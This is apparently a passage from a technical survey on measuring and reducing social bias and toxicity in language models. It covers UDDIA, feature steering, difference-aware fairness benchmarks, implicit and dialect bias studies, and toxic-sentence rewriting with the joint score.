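where p_θ is the model they are adjusting. The p_θ that makes this sum smallest is a mixture of the two attribute-conditioned models:

p_θ(x) = α × p(x | a = 0) + (1 − α) × p(x | a = 1)

Suppose the next word is "doctor" with a probability of 70% in the male-conditioned model and 50% in the female-conditioned one. Mixing them with equal weights debiases the output by making the probability 60% whichever gender the prompt mentions. Detoxifying uses the same formula, but with a weight near zero on the toxic model. If "idiots" has a probability of 19% in the toxic model and 1% in the non-toxic one, a weight of 0.01 on the toxic model gives about 1.2%, while equal weights would give 10%.

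The lemma treats each token separately. A second term in the loss brings in the context c:

Σₓ p_θ(x | c) × KL(p(a | x, c) ‖ p(a | x))

One term in UDDIA lowers the probability of tokens whose attribute looks different in context than on its own. Without this term, the regard gap on simple gender prompts rose from 3.54 to 4.93. When handling several attributes at once, UDDIA adds their losses, which is correct only if the attributes are independent. Yang and colleagues concede that race and toxicity are not independent in real text. They derived a correction but did not implement it.

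#### What happens during generation

UDDIA builds its classifier for a word's gender association from the model's own embeddings, in three steps:

1. Take seed words for each group, such as "she", "her", "woman" and "girl", and find the main direction their embeddings share.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every token in the vocabulary and each group's direction.
3. Divide the similarities by 0.1 and apply the softmax. A token with a similarity of 0.3 to the female direction and 0.1 to the male one is then 88% female.

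While the model writes, the program checks whether its next-word probabilities lie closer to one group's typical words than to the other's. If the imbalance exceeds a threshold, the program adjusts the model by gradient descent until the imbalance is small enough. It changes only the bias terms, which are constants added within the network's layers and are unrelated to social bias. These make up about 0.1% of the parameters, and the program restores them before the next prompt. UDDIA is a borderline case of a plug-and-play method because it alters the weights, though only temporarily.

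Detoxification uses PPLM's toxicity classifier and adjusts the bias terms at every token. This can ruin the text, so the program checks each continuation's perplexity and tries again if it is above a limit. It tunes the upper 18 of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers on the first attempt and three fewer on each new attempt. If no attempt passes, it keeps the most fluent one. In a test on 1,000 prompts, these retries cut perplexity from 47.1 to 22.4, while toxicity probability hardly changed (4.0% without them, 4.3% with them).

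#### Results on gender

Yang and colleagues compared UDDIA with earlier methods on the smallest GPT-2. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Hellinger distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 3.74 | 2.84 | 15.2 | 11.4 |
| Prompt prefix | 3.01 | 2.71 | 21.0 | 10.6 |
| Self-debiasing | 2.86 | 2.26 | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| Projection | 3.61 | 1.77 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
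| UDDIA | 2.28 | 1.45 | 10.9 | 12.7 |

UDDIA was the only method that reduced all three gaps. Human readers' ratings of bias also fell, from 3.60 to 2.88 on a five-point scale, with a small loss of fluency. But the benefit shrank with larger versions of GPT-2, and Yang and colleagues left open whether the method would work on a model the size of GPT-3.

### Less toxic and less equal

The main reason for combining the two goals was that they conflicted. Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contained a gendered word and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. The toxicity gap below is the difference in toxicity probability between the two versions, in percentage points.

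| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap | Regard gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 71.4% | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| Prompt prefix | 40.9% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Projection | 36.0% | 6.9 | 0.40 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 5.1 | 0.87 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 28.3% | 1.7 | 1.14 |
| UDDIA, both goals | 10.0% | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Of the earlier methods, DExperts lowered toxicity the most, but it widened the gender gap in toxicity and, very slightly, the one in regard. The wider toxicity gap matters more than its size suggests because overall toxicity fell. Before steering, one gender's prompts were about 5% more likely than the other's to lead to toxic text, and with DExperts they were about 30% more likely. Toxicity still fell steeply for both genders, so DExperts is clearly better than the unsteered model if the concern is how much abuse each group receives, and worse only if the concern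 is relative treatment.

UDDIA with both goals did best on every measure here except speed, where it took 0.70 seconds per token and DExperts took 0.10. But it widened the toxicity gap between dialects when Yang and colleagues ran it on 2,019 pairs of prompts in AAE and standard English. Toxicity probability fell from 83.9% to 23.9% after AAE prompts and from 73.5% to 10.2% after standard English prompts, so the gap grew from 10.4 points to 13.7. AAE prompts had been 1.1 times as likely as standard English prompts to produce toxic text, and became 2.3 times as likely. The seed words for race were mostly names, countries and nationalities, so the classifier probably learned little about dialect from them.

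The good perplexity figures may also overstate the models' fluency, because the redo step selects for low perplexity. Yang and colleagues measured how well the steered models predicted existing Wikipedia text, where redo cannot help. Perplexity rose from 22.8 to 1,580 with UDDIA and to 45,707 with DExperts.

### Word lists and two genders

Most of these methods start with a list of words that someone has compiled. UDDIA's gender list pairs "waitress" with "waiter", but also "nun" with "priest" and "witch" with "wizard", which are hardly equivalent. It has no words for non-binary people, so the method does nothing to equalise text about them. Yang and colleagues say they were limited to two genders by the available datasets.

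Race is harder to handle than gender because it has few matched words like "he" and "she". On simple prompts about race, UDDIA reduced the regard gap only from 15.4 to 12.1, while a prefix found by search reduced it to 7.2. Yang and colleagues attribute UDDIA's weaker result to names such as "Lee", which is on the list for Asian people but is also a surname of many white and Black Americans. Liang and colleagues say their definitions of bias largely reflect one view and may not hold in other cultures or periods.

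### Feature steering in aligned models

Sparse autoencoders allow steering without such lists, since they find features in a model's activations on their own. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, an aligned model. They chose 29 features related to bias or politics and turned each one up or down by adding a multiple of its direction. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that covers nine kinds of social bias, including age, disability and gender. Many of the questions don't give enough information to choose between two people, and a biased model picks the stereotypical one.

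Steering factors between −5 and 5 left the model's general knowledge largely intact for all 29 features, but stronger steering damaged it. Within that range, two features, one related to neutrality and impartiality and the other to multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories. Setting the multiple perspectives feature to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%.

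The features' labels were a poor guide to their effects. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than an immigration feature did. This can happen because the researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, and those texts may not match its effect on the output. Anthropic also found in limited tests that written instructions were about as precise as feature steering, and they require far fewer resources.

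An aligned model may also have little overt bias left to remove. In an example from the appendix of Durmus and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Sonnet, without steering, offered several completions of a sentence about a nurse, some with "she" and some with "he". *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An overall bias score did not show this difference.

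Like earlier work, *Acmite* (2026) applies mutual information to gender bias, but it uses explicit stereotype concepts as signals in both training and generation. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tests models including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 and concludes that giving a model a different persona redistributes its bias instead of reducing it.

### When equal treatment is wrong

UDDIA sometimes produced nonsensical sentences as it made probabilities more equal across groups. In the samples that Yang and colleagues print, one man "worked as a waitress" and another was described as a "pregnant woman with a child".

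Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that equal output across groups is often the wrong goal. The US military draft has applied only to men. A shop that bans headwear may turn away a job applicant who insists on wearing a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. In such cases, a model that gives the same answer for both groups is mistaken. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed reward models for ignoring group differences.

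They wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the groups should get different answers, and in the other half the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness asks how often the model is right when it singles out a group:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be equal)

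A model that correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly does so in 200 of another 1,000, scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness, which is the share of its distinctions that were correct. In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were almost perfect on the usual fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of these measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to "neither" when given such an instruction.

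Four of the eight sets test facts or law, and for these the objection is hard to dispute. The other four depend on values. In one of them, the answer marked correct is to make more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. A reader who thinks the state or an employer should ignore race will reject that answer. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share.

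The objection applies especially to methods that delete group information. *GGSS* (2026) steers models that describe images. At the setting with the least bias, the models became much worse at reporting the targeted attribute, such as perceived gender, from close-ups of faces. Ordinary capability tests can miss this loss. At the strength chosen for use, Qwen3-VL-4B lost only 0.4% on a general test of perception and 1.8% on reasoning. A more moderate setting kept much of the debiasing, and the models could still report the attribute.

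Current models still have this problem, but it may depend partly on the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four question sets that depend on values. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They therefore asked models first whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, and then for a decision. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, ahead of prompts that defined both principles or included worked examples. That score covers only questions where different treatment is the expected answer, so a model could also raise it by distinguishing between groups everywhere. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's answer to the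 first question, its final decision did not always improve and sometimes got worse.

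## Implicit bias that survives alignment training

Aligned models usually disagree with a stereotype that a prompt states openly, but they may reproduce it when the prompt takes another form. Researchers measure the difference with pairs of prompts. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) wrote 9,232 such prompts for *Aligned but Blind*. In the explicit form, the model rates how far it agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit form, the model gets the words "wallet" and "revolver" and has to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The two prompts have nearly the same length and content, but the second looks like a sorting exercise, and neither possible answer is openly racist.

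### From reaction times to word choices

The implicit prompt developed indirectly from the Implicit Association Test, through steps that Lin and Li (2025) describe in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*. Researchers first replaced human reaction times with the cosine similarity of word embeddings. By this measure, a model associates engineers with men if its vector for "engineer" is closer to the vectors for male words than to those for female words. Researchers later applied the same method to sentence vectors. They turned to prompts because large models have many layers that are hard to interpret, and companies often keep the vectors private.

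Bai and colleagues turn the answers to their Julia and Ben prompt into a score:

bias = (Julia's wedding words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1

Suppose the list has seven wedding words and seven office words. If Julia gets six wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. A complete stereotype scores 1, no association scores 0, and a complete reversal scores −1.

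Eight aligned models from 2023 and 2024 showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one trial with "black" and "white", GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Yet the same model correctly declined to choose on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* reports a similar gap in six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In its association test, the model fills two blanks, as in "__ is good as __ is bad", from a list of ten names or other words, five for each group. For gender and occupations, the models filled both blanks in line with the stereotype in 73% to 100% of trials, but they agreed with the stereotype in at most 55% of trials when it was stated openly.

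For race, the implicit scores were only 0.27 to 0.46. These can't be compared directly with the explicit scores of 0.01 or less, because the two scales have different baselines. A model with no racial preference should never agree with the stereotype, which gives an explicit score of 0. On the implicit test, a model would score 0.28 by picking two of the ten words at random, and 0.50 by taking one from each group in random order. The evidence of implicit bias in this test is therefore strong for occupations and weak for race.

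### Dialect as the only cue

The word "black" in a prompt hints at race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) avoids such words by using texts in African American English (AAE) that never mention race. The idea comes from linguists who play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

Their main set contains 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard English. "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" becomes "I am so happy" and so on. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives from old surveys of racial stereotypes. The association of an adjective with AAE is:

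q = average of log(P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | standard text))

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the AAE text and 0.1% after the standard text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. People who write in different dialects tend to write about different subjects, so Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with unmatched tweets and got similar results overall.

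Hofmann and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-2 and two other early models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were also among the five that Americans most often chose to describe Black people in surveys published in 1933 and 1951. When asked about Black people directly, the later models gave much more favourable adjectives, and those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

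Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models linked AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In mock trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE users and 22.8% of standard English users. The tweets had nothing to do with crime, so these rates don't predict what a model would do with real evidence, but they show that dialect alone can change its decision. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

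To see what preference training changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. They rated the top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average for direct questions about Black people, which measure overt stereotypes, rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for AAE texts, which measure covert stereotypes, went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The gap between the two grew from 1.37 to 2.08 because the overt stereotypes became more favourable.

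### Rating two dialects side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, whereas an employer who ranks applicants has to compare them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of comparison on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The models saw each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other.

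Kondapally and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's d, the average gap in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated the tweets separately, standard English got better ratings on nearly every trait, though many effects were small. All three models rated it more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. Putting the two versions side by side widened most gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. The amplification was less consistent in other Llama models they tested.

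The largest gaps concerned articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which are close to judgements about standard grammar and spelling. These gaps could therefore reflect judgements of the writing rather than the writer, although the two versions express the same intent and the gaps extended to traits such as intelligence and politeness. In a hiring system, an applicant could lose a place because of either kind of judgement.

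Kondapally and colleagues also tried naming the dialect in the prompt. This increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini with side-by-side ratings, but slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama with separate ratings. The researchers present the increase as contrary to the 2024 result of Hofmann and colleagues, in which overt mentions of race led to milder stereotypes. The experiments are hard to compare because Hofmann and colleagues replaced the text with a mention of race, while Kondapally and colleagues kept the text and added a label.

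Finally, they tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B by training it to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the gap for some traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened it for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side ratings, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than training it, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

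### When an aligned model treats race as colour

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. The two versions share the same pretraining, so this is a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. The prompts link "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant words, innocence or guilt, and harmless objects or weapons. An unbiased model should reject nearly all the explicit statements and so score near 0%. On the implicit prompts, the model has to put either "black" or "white" after the negative item, so an unbiased score is 50%.

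Alignment lowered explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The 49.6% figure calls for some caution, because a base model that agreed or disagreed at random would also score around 50%. The rise in implicit bias is clearer, because the aligned model nearly always paired "black" with the negative item.

Two variations of the test suggest that the aligned model showed this bias because it behaved as if the original prompts were about colours. When Sun and colleagues told it to treat black and white purely as colours, implicit bias stayed at 93.6%. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it fell to 38.5%, which means that the model more often gave the negative item to the white name.

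The 91.4% may not measure racial bias. Many guns are black, and English has long used the colour for bad things, as in "black mood". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, but an association that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat Black people worse, and the result with names suggests that it wouldn't.

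Nor does the increase under alignment appear in every study:

| Study | Comparison | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Fell | No significant change |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, base and aligned | 49.6% → 8.1% | 64.1% → 91.4% |
| *Explicit vs. Implicit* | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B during DPO | Fell to almost zero | Roughly stable |

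In all three studies, alignment reduced explicit bias without reducing implicit bias, which fits the earlier finding that DPO leaves much of a model's ability to write toxic text in place. Only Sun and colleagues found that alignment made implicit bias worse. Two of the studies also link implicit bias to model size. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.03 for explicit bias and 0.72 for implicit bias, and smaller Llama models generally had more explicit bias and less implicit bias.

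#### Looking for race in the activations

Sun and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They applied it to the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. Ask the model whether a placeholder word refers to race or colour, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Run the association prompt and save the activation for "black" or "white" at one layer.
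3. Ask the question again with the saved activation in the placeholder's position, and record the new probabilities.
4. Repeat this for each layer and average the changes.

The race-blind score is the change in the probability of "colour" minus the change in the probability of "race". If patching raises "colour" by 0.12 and lowers "race" by 0.07, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the activation favours the colour reading.

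| Words in the association prompt | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ordinary prompt had almost the same effect as the one that mentioned colours, and the two effects followed nearly the same pattern from layer to layer (a correlation of 0.94). This is good evidence that the aligned model represented the words as colours. Sun and colleagues propose that its safety training takes effect only when the model represents race, so the training doesn't prevent the association when the model represents the words as colours.

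The evidence that alignment caused the change is less clear. Sun and colleagues interpret the base model's scores near zero as awareness of both meanings. But the base model also scored near zero with names, where race is the obvious answer, so it may have responded weakly to the question. A second method supports their interpretation. When each model described its own activations for "black" and "white" in words, the aligned model gave 74% fewer descriptions related to race on implicit prompts.

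### Adding race instead of erasing it

If the model is biased because it reads "black" and "white" as colours, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the prompt "Race: black and white" and substituted them for the ordinary activations during the association test. In the aligned 8B model, this reduced implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell the most, from 90% to 57.5%. Replacing activations in early layers worked best, and doing so after layer 18 had little or no effect.

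They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous mention of black and white led to a statement about race. Training only the early layers reduced implicit bias to 42.3%, closer to the ideal 50% than the first method. It also reduced explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5% and biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. Training all the layers lowered explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, up from 0.7%. Many of the training examples described discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to talk about unfairness as well as to recognise race.

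The proposed explanation is that a model avoids bias once it recognises race. But the patching and intervention experiments used the aligned 8B model, which often failed to avoid bias even when the subject was plainly race. It agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The experiments show that adding race to the activations can reduce the association, but they don't yet show that the proposed explanation accounts for the 70B model being explicitly unbiased and implicitly biased.

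The approach is the reverse of projection and concept erasure, which delete information about a group. Each may suit a different kind of model. In a base model with no training against stereotypes, group information may lead directly to a stereotyped word, so deleting it can help. In an aligned model, the same information may also trigger restraint, so deleting it could remove the restraint too. Sun and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on the same model, so this is still a conjecture. Bai and colleagues similarly say they don't necessarily want a model with no implicit associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

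### Seven models in 2026

The results of the largest recent test are more confusing. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and political party. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells security for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding faults that standard tests miss. However, they published results detailed enough for others to check their conclusions.

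Two of their seven tasks are explicit. In one, the model chooses which of two people should get a role or a benefit, and in the other, it chooses which of two sentences is more plausible. Four are implicit, such as filling a blank with the name of a group or assigning two invented people to jobs. The seventh, writing a short text, falls in between. The stereotype score is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that match the stereotype, and 0.5 means no preference.

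In their abstract, Kumar and colleagues write that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones. Their own averages often show the opposite:

| Model | Explicit average | Implicit average | Choosing a person | Assigning jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
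| Grok-4.1, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Four of the seven models score higher on the explicit tasks. This is true even of GPT-5.4-mini, which has the largest gap in the abstract (0.43). It scored 1.00 when choosing between people and 0.57 when completing sentences.

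Scores depended more on the particular task than on whether it was explicit or implicit. Among the explicit tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.91 on choosing a person but only 0.16 on judging plausibility. Among the implicit tasks, it scored 0.99 on filling blanks and 0.15 on continuing a story. The results support the broader claim that no single test reliably measures a model's bias, but not the claim that alignment has moved bias from explicit tasks to implicit ones.

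The wording of the prompts probably explains some of the high scores. The job-assignment prompt has the model decide "based on common societal perceptions", and the fill-in-the-blank prompt has it choose the "most contextually logical" group. A model that follows these instructions may be reporting a stereotype without endorsing it. Some scores are also based on few answers because refusals are left out. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.00 for choosing a person is based on only 136 answers to 2,478 prompts.

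The finding about refusals is more convincing. When asked to fill a blank with the name of a racial group, the models refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description and 3.4% of those with a positive one. For Indian castes, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. Models sometimes declined to call a low caste "polluted" but hardly ever declined to call a high caste "pure", though the second answer implies much the same ranking. Still, they refused few of the negative prompts, and when they answered, they nearly always picked the stereotypical group.

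Kumar and colleagues also argue that bias is strongest where researchers have built few tests. Caste, with one benchmark, had an average bias score of 0.73, while race, with seven, had 0.61. The pattern is loose, since gender (eight benchmarks) and geography (one) both scored about 0.65. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that more testing reduces bias.

### Do word choices predict decisions?

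Most of these tests force a choice. If a prompt requires "black" after one word and "white" after the other, a model cannot answer that the words are unrelated. Sun and colleagues also set the models to always give their most likely answer, so a preference of 51 to 49 could produce the same word every time. A score of 91.4% therefore shows how consistently a model chooses one way, but not how strong its preference is. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this problem in their adjective test by comparing probabilities directly.

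The best evidence that word choices matter comes from Bai and colleagues, who paired the association test with small decisions. In one, GPT-4 invented profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% with no association, it would be 73% with a complete one.

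However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the words it had just paired could have influenced its decision. The decisions also resemble the association test, because each assigns two people to two roles. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, its answers were less biased. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. Some bias remained, since it was least willing to give an unfavourable role to someone from the advantaged group.

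In the 2026 results, GPT-5.4-mini almost never followed the stereotype when it assigned jobs, with a score of 0.07, but always did when it chose between two people. Here too, the model's behavior on one forced-choice task did not predict its behavior on another. Every model scored close to the maximum when choosing a person, so no association test could have distinguished between them on that task.

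Bai and colleagues call the association test a first indicator of a problem and note that psychologists still dispute how well the human version predicts behaviour. Kondapally and colleagues likewise warn that their ratings don't translate directly into real decisions, where a person may review the model's output. But both studies found more bias when a model compared people or texts directly. An employer who wants a model to rank applicants should therefore test it on ranking applications that differ only in name or dialect.

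## Rewriting toxic sentences

The methods so far change what a model is likely to write. Text detoxification instead takes a toxic sentence that a person or a model has already written and tries to make it civil while keeping its content. For example, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" can become "so why would anyone believe this person?" A social network could suggest the second version to the user instead of deleting the post.

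Researchers usually restrict the task to vulgar or profane wording. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) includes sentences with an unfriendly message but excludes hateful ones that directly insult people or groups. This boundary is hard to apply because "this moron" is also a direct insult.

### Replacing words and paraphrasing

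*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) introduced two methods that don't require toxic sentences paired with civil versions. The first, CondBERT, edits individual words. A simple classifier gives each word a weight for toxicity, and CondBERT masks the words with high weights. BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in text, then proposes one or more words for each gap. The rest of the sentence stays the same, which preserves its content. But a word that fits the gap can still change the meaning, as when "love" replaces "hate" in "I hate this town".

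ParaGeDi, the second method, rewrites the whole sentence. It uses a paraphraser, a model trained to restate a sentence in other words, and re-weights the paraphraser's next-word probabilities with GeDi's comparison of toxic and non-toxic control codes. The paraphraser's training keeps the result close to the original.

*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) adapts DExperts' two models, the expert and the anti-expert, to editing. MaRCo masks the words on which the two models disagree most, then fills the gaps by favouring the expert's predictions over the anti-expert's. Unlike CondBERT, which gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs, MaRCo takes context into account, so it can also mask an ordinary word that is demeaning in a particular sentence.

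In the human evaluation, crowdworkers compared pairs of rewrites from MaRCo, CondBERT and ParaGeDi and chose the less toxic one. They could also flag bad grammar, but they were not asked whether a rewrite kept the original meaning, so they could still choose one that changed the subject. One of ParaGeDi's rewrites, "I would not eat food touched by a monk", contains no rude words but still expresses disgust at monks.

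### ParaDetox and its unrewritable sentences

A model can learn the task more directly from pairs of toxic and civil sentences, but such pairs rarely exist until somebody writes them. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, paid crowdworkers to do so. They took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Jigsaw's data, Reddit and Twitter, and put them through three tasks:

1. Three workers each rewrite the sentence so that it is no longer offensive but means the same, or choose "I can't rewrite the text".
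2. Workers compare the rewrite with the original and judge whether the meanings match.
3. Workers check the rewrite for insults and swear words.

Workers who could not rewrite a sentence could say that it was meaningless, that it was not offensive, or that removing the offence would change its meaning. "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" is an example of the last kind, because the insult is most of the message. Logacheva and colleagues left such sentences out of the collection. They paid for a "can't rewrite" answer only if at least one other worker agreed, and for a rewrite only if it passed both checks.

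The process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences and cost about $812. The other 40% of sentences had no usable rewrite, either because workers could not rewrite them or because the rewrites failed a check. Workers mostly made small edits, averaging 1.36 changes per sentence, and shortened the average sentence from 12.1 words to 10.4.

Logacheva and colleagues then trained BART, a sequence-to-sequence model, which reads a complete sentence and writes a new one. The models trained on pairs beat the earlier methods by a large margin in both automatic and human evaluation. However, because the training data left out sentences that could not be rewritten, it contained no examples in which the right answer is to decline.

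A model trained to rewrite toxic sentences can miss disguised spellings. In examples from *DetoxLLM* (2024), a model trained on ParaDetox left "what a rub_ish excuse for a reason" unchanged, while a LLaMA model rewrote it as "What a poor reason for an excuse." More fluent models make other mistakes. A BART model rewrote a rude demand to delete a page and be quiet as "Please remove the page and turn off the computer."

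Large language models can also rewrite toxic sentences without further training. *GPT-DETOX* (Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an instruction, with or without a few example pairs. With the best set of examples, the model outperformed the earlier models on ParaDetox.

### The joint score

Researchers score a rewrite on style accuracy, similarity and fluency, and multiply the results. Style accuracy is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite is non-toxic. Similarity is usually the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two sentences. Measures of fluency vary. The joint score is the average product over n sentences:

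J = (1/n) Σᵢ styleᵢ × similarityᵢ × fluencyᵢ

A rewrite with a style score of 0.90, a similarity of 0.80 and a fluency of 0.95 therefore gets 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684. Multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging avoids giving credit to a system whose outputs all fail. Suppose a system copies half of its inputs and replaces the other half with a polite but irrelevant sentence. Its average style and similarity could both be 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25. Multiplying the scores for each sentence first would give an average of zero.

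Each part is easy to satisfy alone, as these invented scores for the sentence about the "moron" show:

| Output | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so why would anyone believe this person?" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| The original, copied | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| "Have a nice day." | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| "so why would anyone believe this?" | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.704 |

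The product is low for the copy and the irrelevant reply, but not necessarily for the deletion in the last row. Removing "moron" leaves a fluent sentence that shares most of its words with the original but casts doubt on a claim instead of a person. Deletion usually damages grammar more than this, but it can be hard to outperform.

### The TextDetox competitions

Two competitions each compared many systems on the same sentences. TextDetox 2024 covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic, with 600 test sentences for each. In 2025 the organisers added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*).

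These are average joint scores for the nine languages that both competitions covered. The human readers judged 100 sentences per language. The judge model in 2025 was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on human ratings.

| | 2024, automatic | 2024, human readers | 2025, automatic | 2025, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.822 |
| Best system | 0.523 | 0.774 | 0.685 | 0.812 |
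| Deleting listed words | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Copying the original | 0.126 | not tested | 0.475 | 0.432 |

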